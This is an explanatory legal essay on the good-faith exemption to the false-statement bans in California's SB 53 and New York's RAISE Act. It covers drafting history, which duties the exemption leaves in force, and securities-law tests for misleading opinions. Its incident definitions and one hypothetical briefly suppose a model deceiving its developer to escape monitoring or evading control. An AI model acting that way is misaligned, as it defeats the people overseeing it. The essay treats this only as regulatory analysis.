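# Good-faith and reasonableness defenses in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

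## The two laws and the good-faith clause they share

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws that regulate the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, applies from 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers to publish a document describing how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, follow it, and tell the state when something goes seriously wrong, but neither limits how dangerous a model may be.

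Such a system works only if what developers tell the public is true. Both laws therefore forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, where "material" means important enough to affect the audience's judgment. Both also exempt a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Lawyers call this kind of exemption a safe harbor, a rule that shields conduct from liability if it meets stated conditions. As of December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on this good-faith clause, so any interpretation has to rely on the text, the legislative history and comparable laws.

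### Who the laws cover

Both laws use computing power to define which models they cover. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model of that size. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

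New York uses the same definitions in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026), which repealed and replaced the first version of the RAISE Act. The new text covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in both states. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

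- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and from lawful activity of the federal government. These two laws therefore do not cover a false claim about a chatbot's accuracy or its effect on jobs, though such a claim may break other laws.

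### What developers must publish and report

The central document is the frontier AI framework, a developer's written protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A large frontier developer must write one, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company. California asks the developer to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Both states let the developer choose the substance, including its thresholds and safeguards, and then hold it to those choices. The developer must review the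 framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report at or before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under its framework. It may put all this in a system card, the longer technical document that AI companies already tend to publish with a model. Most of a company's formal statements about catastrophic risk appear in these summaries.

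Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. That information could be important evidence in a later dispute over whether a company believed what it published.

Other information goes only to the state. Large frontier developers send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In California the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, and in New York they go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules to implement the act.

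All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same offices. Three kinds of incident involve actual harm: unauthorized access to model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth kind, which requires no actual harm, occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. California requires the report within 15 days of discovering the incident, while New York requires it within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Both laws require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

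### The statement ban and its exemption

The statement ban is in section 22757.12(e) of California's Business and Professions Code and section 1421(4) of New York's General Business Law. A frontier developer of any size may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework.

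Neither law's text limits the ban to required documents such as frameworks and transparency reports, so on its face the ban also covers blog posts, interviews and committee testimony about catastrophic risk or the framework.

The good-faith clause directly follows the ban and has the same wording in both laws, except that California uses "does not apply" where New York uses "shall not apply". The clause joins its two conditions with "and", so it protects neither a sincere statement that was unreasonable nor a reasonable-sounding statement that the speaker did not believe. Neither legislature defined "good faith" or "reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption applies only to the subdivision that contains the ban, so it does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework.

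### Penalties and who can seek them

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty on any of four grounds, which are the same in both states:

- It fails to publish or transmit a required document, or the document does not comply with the law.
- It makes a statement that the statement ban forbids.
- It fails to report a critical safety incident.
- It fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

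California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states the amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. New York's act also expressly rules out a private right of action, so members of the public cannot sue under it.

Both laws ban every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but their penalty sections apply only to large ones. Suppose a startup with $200 million in revenue trains a model above the computing threshold and falsely announces that its tests found no weapons risk. The startup has broken the ban in both states, but neither penalty section applies to it. SB 53 would still protect some of its employees in California if they reported the violation. The law prohibits any frontier developer from retaliating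 against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so one who had reasonable cause to believe the announcement broke the law could report it to the Attorney General. Whether a prosecutor or a private plaintiff could use another statute against the startup is a separate question.

### How the clause entered the California bill

In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener carried SB 1047, a bill that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener drew on their June 2025 report for his new bill, SB 53, but the report does not propose a good-faith clause.

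*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) suggests that lawmakers could borrow the notion of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity to protect whistleblowers who report conduct that is risky and breaks company policy but is not illegal. It also supports a safe harbor for outside researchers who test AI models, because companies' terms of service often forbid that work and expose the researchers to bans or lawsuits. A footnote distinguishes this safe harbor from proposals to protect other parties, "such as foundation model developers". For developers, the report suggests only that a company might reduce its exposure to lawsuits by meeting common transparency standards and letting third parties verify its claims. It bases this protection on verification and does not mention the company's state of mind.

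The report helps explain the ban. Bommasani and colleagues recounted how ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain or speculative. They wanted AI policy to prevent a similar gap between what a company knows and what it tells the public. A good-faith exemption would have done little to protect a company in that position, so the clause is at least compatible with their example, though they did not ask for it.

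The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the bill, as amended on 8 July, in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025. The bill prohibited large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their management of that risk. The summary mentions no exception for honest mistakes. The bill still left the penalty amount blank.

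The clause was in the bill as amended on 5 September. In its September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the same committee listed it among the changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers had also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies' assessments of internal-use risk, previously public, had been moved into confidential summaries. The committee did not record which opponent asked for the clause or what kind of mistaken statement its drafters had in mind.

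The list leaves out a change in the other direction, which widened the ban on false statements. In July the ban covered only statements about catastrophic risk and its management. The September text also covered statements about whether a large developer was implementing and complying with its framework. By September a developer also had to "comply with" its safety protocol, whereas in July it only had to write, implement and publish it. At some point in the same eight weeks, lawmakers gave developers an exemption that applies to all the subjects the ban covers.

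The committee also described the clause in two ways. In its list of concessions, it wrote that the clause limits the ban by "exempting" certain statements, which means a statement can be false and misleading and still be exempt. In its summary of the bill's provisions, it wrote that the clause "clarifies" that a materially false or misleading statement does not include one made reasonably and in good faith, which places such a statement outside the definition of what is banned. The enacted wording, under which the subdivision "does not apply" to such a statement, fits the first description better. The difference bears on which side has to prove good faith in court.

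In a joint letter that the committee quoted in September, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error risked "punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes". They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and for enforcement to focus on material failures. The new clause did not address their complaint, which was about documents and deadlines, and the enacted law contains no correction period.

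The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's tracking page *CA SB53*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

The clause appears to be unchanged as of December 2026. The codified text that took effect on 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, matches the bill that Newsom signed. A law from California's 2026 session would ordinarily not take effect until 1 January 2027, so an earlier change would have required an urgency statute. The law firm Wilson Sonsini compared the state laws during 2026 and treated California's ban as similar to a newer Illinois ban that has a good-faith exemption.

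### New York's move away from "knowingly"

New York began with a different rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which both houses passed that year, said that a large developer must not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents the law required. The entry *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, dates the enactment to 19 December 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the replacement text, S8828, on 8 January 2026, and the governor signed it on 27 March.

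The replacement follows California closely. Its opening findings repeat many of SB 53's, down to the remark that the state is leading the world in AI innovation "through companies large and small". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a law firm's client alert, describes the result in its title. The rule on false statements changed in nearly every respect:

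| | Original RAISE Act (2025) | Amended RAISE Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it binds | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | All frontier developers; large ones also for statements about their frameworks |
| Where the statement appears | In or regarding documents required by the law | Anywhere |
| Subject of the statement | Anything in those documents | Catastrophic risk, its management, or the framework |
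| Omissions | Named expressly | Not named |
| State of mind | The developer must act "knowingly" | No knowledge requirement; the good-faith clause applies |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The row on state of mind matters most for the good-faith clause. Suppose a company falsely announces that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. Its staff sincerely believed the claim, but they had run only a handful of tests, and any competent evaluator would have known that these were too few. Under the original wording, the company broke no rule on false statements because it did not speak "knowingly". Under the amended wording, the company is liable because the clause requires a statement to be reasonable as well as made in good faith, and this one was unreasonable. A company that knew its claim was false would have been liable under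 either text.

On this point the amended law is stricter than the one it replaced, although the amendment weakened the act overall. The original act prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the Attorney General seek an injunction. The amendment removed both provisions and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were. Removing the word "omissions" may also help developers, though a statement that leaves out something important can still be misleading. The findings attached to S8828 don't explain why New York dropped "knowingly", but the most likely reason is that the drafters adopted California's subdivision whole.

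### The same clause in Illinois

Illinois has since become the third state with a law of this type. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Section 10(f) of the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the ban and the good-faith clause in the same terms as California's. The clause remained in the signed law; a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists a limited safe harbor for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

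*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison for the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Because the clause is worded identically in all three, judges in one state would naturally look to a ruling on it from another, although that ruling would not bind them.

Illinois's penalties match New York's. The main difference, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), is that Illinois requires a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. California's lawmakers removed a similar requirement in the same round of amendments that added the good-faith clause. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, the auditor must see unredacted versions of the published documents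 and describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and the reasons for it. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. An Illinois court deciding whether a company's claim of compliance was reasonable could therefore compare the company's account with an independent auditor's. California and New York require no equivalent audit.

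## Which duties the clause covers and which it does not

The good-faith clause can excuse a company's false statements, but not its failure to follow its own framework. If a company tells the public that it followed its framework, and honestly and reasonably believes this, it may escape a penalty for the statement even if it is false. It can still face a penalty for failing to follow the framework. The text of both laws strongly supports this reading, although some situations are hard to classify.

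### What "this subdivision" means

In California statutes, chapters contain sections, sections contain lettered subdivisions, and subdivisions may contain numbered paragraphs. In the California Legislature's codified text of section 22757.12, subdivision (a) contains the compliance duty, (c) covers transparency reports, (d) covers confidential summaries, (e) contains the statement ban and the good-faith clause, and (f) contains the rules on redactions. The duty to report incidents is in another section, 22757.13.

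The clause begins "This subdivision does not apply", so it creates an exception only to subdivision (e) and leaves the other duties in force. The word "subdivision" looks deliberate, because the Legislature used broader terms nearby. Subdivision (f) refers to documents that a developer publishes "to comply with this section", and the rule on falling share prices applies "for the purposes of this chapter". The Legislature could have used either phrase if it had wanted to excuse every honest mistake. SB 53's operative text uses "good faith" only once more, for employees who report concerns through a company's internal process.

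The clause also exempts only "a statement", so it does not cover a skipped test, a missing report or an unreported incident. That would be true even if a court decided that "subdivision" was a mistake for "section". The broader word would matter mainly for a false statement in a transparency report, which subdivision (c) also governs.

New York's text works the same way. Section 1421 contains the framework duty in its first subdivision and the ban and the clause in its fourth, while incident reporting is in section 1422. New York changed other parts of California's model, including the incident deadline, but kept the word "subdivision".

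The penalty sections support the same reading. Both list a forbidden statement and a failure to comply with the framework as separate grounds for a penalty, as does a bill analysis prepared for the California Legislature. Neither section mentions the developer's state of mind, so good faith matters only when the penalty is for a forbidden statement.

Readers outside the legislature understood SB 53 the same way. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed the bill, it wrote that companies would be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer posted on an online forum, mentions the exception only alongside the ban on false or misleading statements. Neither source would bind a court, but Anthropic did not describe a broader defense even though it would have benefited from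 one.

### An outside test that never happened

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new frontier model for biological weapons risk before release. For one model, an employee cancels the laboratory's session to reschedule it, and a colleague mistakes the canceled booking for a completed test. The company releases the model, and its transparency report states, by honest mistake, that the laboratory tested it.

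The company has broken the compliance duty because it promised a test before release and none took place. The reason does not matter. A test a month later might reduce the penalty but would not undo the breach, because neither law has a correction period.

The company in this example would have trouble claiming that it had changed its framework, because nobody decided to change anything. A company that did decide to drop a test might release the model first and publish the new framework afterwards, since both laws give a developer 30 days to publish a material change.

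The sentence in the transparency report is false, and probably material because readers would rely on an outside test when judging whether the model is safe. The clause still excuses it if the company was honest and reasonable. The company was honest on these facts, but whether it was reasonable depends on how it checked. It would have a good case if it had received a mistaken confirmation from the laboratory, and a poor one if it had only glanced at a calendar.

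The clause would not protect the company if it learned of the mistake in March and repeated the claim in April. It is less clear whether leaving the old report online would count as making the statement again. The clause covers a statement that "was made" in good faith, which suggests that a court should judge good faith at the time of publication. Neither law expressly requires a developer to correct a transparency report.

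SB 53's whistleblower protection would cover an employee who assesses these risks and reports the mix-up to the Attorney General, because skipping the test is a violation even if the clause excuses the false statement.

The table shows which penalty grounds remain after a large developer makes a materially false statement about its framework, assuming the developer's required documents have no other defect.

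| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework kept, statement excusable | None | None |
| Framework kept, statement not excusable | Forbidden statement, § 22757.12(e) | Forbidden statement, § 1421(4) |
| Framework broken, statement excusable | Failure to comply with framework, § 22757.12(a) | Failure to comply with framework, § 1421(1) |
| Framework broken, statement not excusable | Both grounds | Both grounds |

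A company can follow its framework and still make a false statement about it. If a company had one laboratory test its model, as promised in its framework, but announced that three had done so, only the ban on false statements would apply.

The grounds are the same in both states, but the maximum penalties differ when both grounds apply. In California, the clause could reduce the company's maximum penalty by at most half, from $2 million to $1 million. New York's higher maximum applies to a "subsequent" violation, and the act does not specify whether that includes a second violation in the same lawsuit, so the maximum total could be $2 million or $4 million.

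### Whether a court could excuse the skipped test anyway

The company's best argument is that nobody can follow a long technical document perfectly, so "comply with" must mean "take reasonable care to comply with". This reading has some support in the opening findings of both laws, which state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Due care is a term from negligence law, under which a company that took sensible precautions is usually not liable for an accident.

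SB 53's drafting history is the main obstacle to this argument. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that distinguished between knowing and unknowing violations. An unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe would have carried a penalty of at most $10,000, and a first offender would have had 30 days to fix it. The highest penalties would have applied only to knowing violations that created such a risk. The amendments would also have required auditors to assess whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its protocol.

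None of this is in the enacted law. The July draft treated honest mistakes more leniently, but lawmakers replaced it with a single maximum penalty for all violations. Even that draft reduced the penalty for unknowing violations rather than excusing them, apart from the chance to correct a minor first offense.

Lawmakers also did not act on the business groups' requests that the committee recorded on 11 September. LegiScan's bill history shows no amendment after 5 September, and the Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 59 votes to 7. Inaction in the last days of a session is weak evidence of what lawmakers intended, but it does not help the company.

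SB 53 also instructs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". Its main purpose is to give the public accurate information about safety practices, and an unwritten defense for companies that don't follow their published commitments would work against that. The amended RAISE Act has no such instruction, so a New York court would have slightly more freedom to recognize such a defense.

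A narrower argument could succeed in small cases. California courts sometimes accept "substantial compliance" with a statute, where a party did everything essential to the statute's purpose and missed only a technicality. A court could apply the same idea to a framework if the laboratory tested the model on time but delivered its paperwork a day late. This would be much harder if the laboratory never ran the test.

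New York's act has a provision, absent from California's, that lets a large developer argue that another person or factor "may be responsible for any alleged harm, injury or damage" from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. If the laboratory had caused the mix-up, the company might cite this provision. The argument would probably fail, because the provision concerns responsibility for harm, and the Attorney General can sue over a skipped test without alleging harm.

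An honest mistake is more likely to affect the size of the penalty. Neither law sets a minimum or defines the "severity" on which the amount depends. A judge could treat an accidental breach as less severe than a deliberate one, or look only at how dangerous the untested model was. The Attorney General could also decide not to sue.

### Frameworks that leave the decision to the company

Developers write their own frameworks, so they can build room for reasonable judgment into their promises. Suppose the company had promised an outside test only for models that its safety committee "judges to pose a significant biological risk". If the committee judged the risk to be low, even wrongly, the company could skip the test without breaking its framework, and it would not need the good-faith clause to defend the decision.

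Companies' published policies rely on judgment in this way. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on determining whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic says in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy that its risk reports will explain whether "we believe" the risks are justified by the benefits, and that it will "aim to" have outside parties review them. A company that promises only to aim for a review keeps its promise if it really tries, even if the review does not happen.

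It is unclear how closely a court would examine such a judgment. The court might check only that the right people met and made a decision, or it might require an honest decision with some factual basis, as courts often do when a contract gives one side discretion. A framework is not a contract, but the comparison is natural because anyone reading that a committee "judges" a risk would expect a real assessment. Under the stricter approach, a test much like the good-faith clause would apply to the compliance duty. That test would come from the company's own wording, so a company that had promised a fixed action could not use it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI relied on "internal expert judgments" in a 2026 dispute over ambiguous wording in its framework.

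Flexible wording is a limited defense. If the committee never met, a claim that it had judged the risk to be low would still be false. A framework that leaves almost everything to the developer's discretion might also fail the requirement to describe how the developer sets thresholds and applies safeguards, especially in New York, which requires that description "in detail".

Still, neither law sets a minimum standard for the promises themselves. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes this among its main complaints. The audits that California's lawmakers dropped would have addressed part of the problem, because auditors would have had to report every instance in which a developer's protocol was too unclear to determine whether the developer had complied.

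Some companies also have more than one safety document, which raises the question of which they must follow. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirement. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with legal requirements, including California's. OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond those requirements.

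If only the legal document counts as the "frontier AI framework", a company can depart from its voluntary policy without breaking the compliance duty. The Attorney General could argue that the statutory definition depends on a document's contents, not its title. A false claim to have followed a voluntary policy is still a statement about managing catastrophic risk, so the statement ban covers it. But if the compliance duty does not apply to the policy, the good-faith clause would remove any penalty for an honest and reasonable mistake about it.

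### False statements in required documents

A prosecutor might try to avoid the good-faith clause by using a different penalty ground. Both laws penalize a large developer that fails to publish or transmit "a compliant document", and the clause would not apply to that charge. Suppose a company runs every test in its framework, but a spreadsheet error leads it to publish the wrong results in its transparency report. The company has kept its framework, and the clause may excuse the false statement (the first row of the table). The Attorney General could still argue that the report is not compliant because the law requires a summary of the assessment's results and the company published something else.

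The text gives this argument some support. A developer that includes its report in a system card complies if it publishes "the information described" in the law, and wrong results are arguably not that information. The findings of both laws also call for "timely and accurate information".

The company would answer that a document is compliant if it covers the required subjects, and that the statement ban deals with whether the contents are true. Courts generally prefer a specific rule to a general one when both could apply. The prosecutor's reading would also make the clause much less useful to companies, because the clause would not protect them in the documents where they make most of their formal statements about catastrophic risk. It would still protect blog posts and interviews, but it seems unlikely that lawmakers wanted to be more forgiving of a casual remark than of an error in a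 long technical report.

The company has the better argument when a report is complete but contains an honest error. The prosecutor has the better argument when a required part is missing in substance, for example when the report claims to summarize an assessment that nobody carried out. The skipped laboratory test falls between these cases, because the law requires the report to describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The choice of charge matters less in that case, because the company has broken its framework anyway.

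The confidential summaries of risk from internal use raise the same problem. The ban is not limited to public statements, and a false summary can mislead an official as easily as a member of the public. A developer might still argue that the summaries are not "statements" because they go to a state office rather than the public. If they are statements, the ban and the clause both apply to them. The summaries are also documents that the developer must transmit, so the Attorney General could again charge a false one as non-compliant and argue that the clause is irrelevant.

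This could reverse the two sides' usual positions. A company accused of sending a non-compliant summary would want the court to treat the case as one about a statement, because it could use the clause only in such a case.

Prosecutors may find it harder to learn of a false summary in California than in New York. California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly allows the office to share incident reports and employees' reports with other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries. New York's office must consider sending summaries to the Attorney General where appropriate.

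New York may also require more documents. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the state's new office has rulemaking authority, under which it may consider requiring further reports, including information after a critical safety incident. Prosecutors might be able to apply the "compliant document" ground to each new document. The office could reduce the uncertainty by defining what makes a document compliant.

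### Mistakes in incident reports and New York filings

Other parts of the two laws treat mistakes differently. In New York, facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred are enough to start the 72-hour reporting deadline. If a developer's staff have seen clear evidence that a model is deceiving them to escape monitoring, the 72 hours have started even if they sincerely believe the evidence is a software bug. A sincere but unreasonable belief neither delays the deadline nor satisfies the good-faith clause.

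California's deadline runs from discovery, which the law does not define, so a company that honestly misread the evidence could argue that it had discovered nothing yet and that its duty to report had not begun. Once the duty has begun, good intentions do not excuse a late report under either law.

The short deadline may force a developer to report before it understands what happened. John Eden warned in *New York's RAISE Act*, a law firm's critique written before the March amendment, that a company might have to choose between filing an inaccurate report and missing the deadline. He saw no safe harbor for a good-faith preliminary report that the company later corrects.

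The amended act partly answers this objection because, like SB 53, it lets a developer file an amended report when the developer discovers new information. Neither law states that an amendment cures an error in the first report, but the good-faith clause may help. If the Attorney General treats the error as a false statement about catastrophic risk, the company can answer that the statement was honest and reasonable under the circumstances, including the need for speed and the incomplete evidence it had after three days. The clause would not help if the Attorney General argued instead that the report was so deficient that the company had failed to report the incident "as required".

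New York's rules for disclosure filings are stricter as written. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a disclosure statement with the new office listing its names, addresses, major owners and contact people. It must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. A company that "submits false information" in the filing can face a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. The provision has no good-faith exception and does not require the error to be material, so an honest mistake about a minor shareholder could lead to a penalty.

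The daily penalty applies while the company "fails to correct false information", so a company that fixes an error quickly should owe little or nothing. The office can also ask for details beyond those listed. If it asked about safety practices, a false answer could violate both the disclosure rule and the ban on false statements, and the good-faith clause would protect the company only from the second charge.

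## When a statement about risk is false or misleading

A company needs the good-faith exemption only if its statement was materially false or misleading, since otherwise it has not broken the ban. Neither law defines those terms. Lawyers will probably look to federal securities law, where courts have long decided when companies misled their investors. Those cases interpret different statutes, so judges applying SB 53 or the RAISE Act may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them.

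### Facts, opinions and forecasts

Some statements report facts. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that "we only ran 34 out of the 40 benchmark challenges" in a test of whether a coding model can break into web applications. OpenAI's records would show whether that is true. If the real number were 30, the statement would be false even if its writer had honestly misread a log.

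Other statements are opinions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the heading "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. "Low" has no exact meaning, and two competent researchers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether the expected harm is low.

The same report also contains forecasts, such as another heading's claim that catastrophic harm from known and some undiscovered kinds of misalignment "is likely to be mitigated". Nobody can check a forecast on the day it appears, and an incident a month later would not prove this one false, because "likely" allows for failure. A court would probably treat it as an opinion about the future.

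Readers cannot always tell from the wording which kind of statement a company has made. OpenAI's system card also states that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement", where High is a level in the company's Preparedness Framework. This reads like a fact about the model, but it could also mean that OpenAI's reviewers looked at the evidence and judged the model to be below that level. On the second reading, the sentence is true as long as the reviewers did make that judgment. OpenAI was more cautious about cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High because it could not rule out that level of capability. Since the card expresses doubt about cybersecurity but not about self-improvement, a reader could reasonably take the sentence about self-improvement as a firm fact.

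Forecasts and opinions can also depend on facts. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed an 11-month gap in these filters and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. If a developer in that position had earlier written that its filters screened every conversation, that would be a false statement of fact, even if the developer believed it. If it had written only that it judged the risk to be low, the later discovery would not by itself make the judgment false.

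### How an opinion can be false or misleading

The leading case on opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, told investors in a share offering document "we believe" that its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares also sued. The funds used a statute that made a company liable for an untrue statement of a material fact, or for leaving out a material fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They did not have to prove intent to deceive.

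The Court held that an opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor released a sharper television last month, her statement is false even if she had not heard about it. If she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, the statement is true as long as she believes it.

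An opinion can still be false in two ways. The speaker may not hold it, which raises questions of proof covered in the discussion of good faith. Or the sentence may contain a false statement of fact, as when the executive says her televisions are the sharpest "because we use a patented technology" but the company has no such technology.

A sincere opinion can also mislead by what it leaves out. Readers assume that a company has made the inquiry its opinion calls for and that the opinion fits what it knows. "We believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead investors if the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. The Court did not require companies to disclose every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer objected, the company could leave out the objection, even if the junior lawyer later proved right.

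A court has to read an opinion together with the surrounding text, including any warnings, and consider the industry's customs. The person suing must identify a specific fact the company left out, and cannot just claim that the opinion lacked a reasonable basis. A company can protect itself by disclosing the basis of its opinion or by making clear how tentative the opinion is.

Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed with this part of the ruling. He thought people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert to decide how much investigation is enough. In his view, a company that sincerely thought it had investigated enough would not mislead anyone, even if others found the investigation inadequate. The majority replied that a speaker's special knowledge gives readers more reason to expect a sound basis for what the speaker says.

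The majority's approach is better suited to AI developers, because outsiders usually cannot test an unreleased model or see a company's internal results. Scalia accepted that investors could presume expertise on matters that the law required a company to include in its filing. The law also requires the risk assessment summaries in a transparency report, so even his approach would let readers expect that the developer had done some real work to support them.

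### A low-risk judgment that omits contrary results

Suppose a large developer writes in a transparency report, "We judge the risk that this model could help someone make a biological weapon to be low." The developer ran five written tests, in which the model was no more useful than a search engine. It also ran a laboratory trial, in which novices with the model completed a difficult procedure twice as often as novices without it. The report describes the written tests but does not mention the trial.

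If the people responsible for the judgment believed it, the statement is not false under *Omnicare*. It is probably still misleading, because the trial was closer to real use than the written tests were, and a reader would expect the company's judgment to fit its best evidence. It would not matter that five results pointed one way and only one the other.

The answer could change if the trial had only four participants and the company found that someone had mixed up the two groups. Leaving out such a weak result would be more like leaving out the junior lawyer's objection. The company could also have avoided the problem by describing the trial and explaining why it gave the result little weight.

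The omission is worse in a transparency report than in an interview, because a reader would take the required summary of results as a fair account of everything the company found.

A published opinion can be much harder to attack if it includes its basis. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, wrote in a summary for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 system card that "we believe" the model was a substantial step above an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with verifiable results. METR named the benchmark it mainly relied on and disclosed that it had also used information from Anthropic, collected through a questionnaire and an interview. Readers can therefore see how much evidence there was and discount the opinion accordingly.

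Anthropic had a chance to review and edit that text before METR approved the final version. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but if a developer published an evaluator's sincere opinion while holding unpublished results that contradicted it, the Attorney General could argue that the developer had itself made a misleading statement. The evaluator's sincerity would be a weak defense, because the statement ban applies to the developer.

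### Which errors are material, and to whom

A false statement violates the ban only if it is material. The usual test for materiality comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a document that asked shareholders to approve the sale of their company. A fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder who was choosing how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information, but it does not have to change the vote. The Court rejected a lower court's broader test, which covered any fact a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important, because companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivial information.

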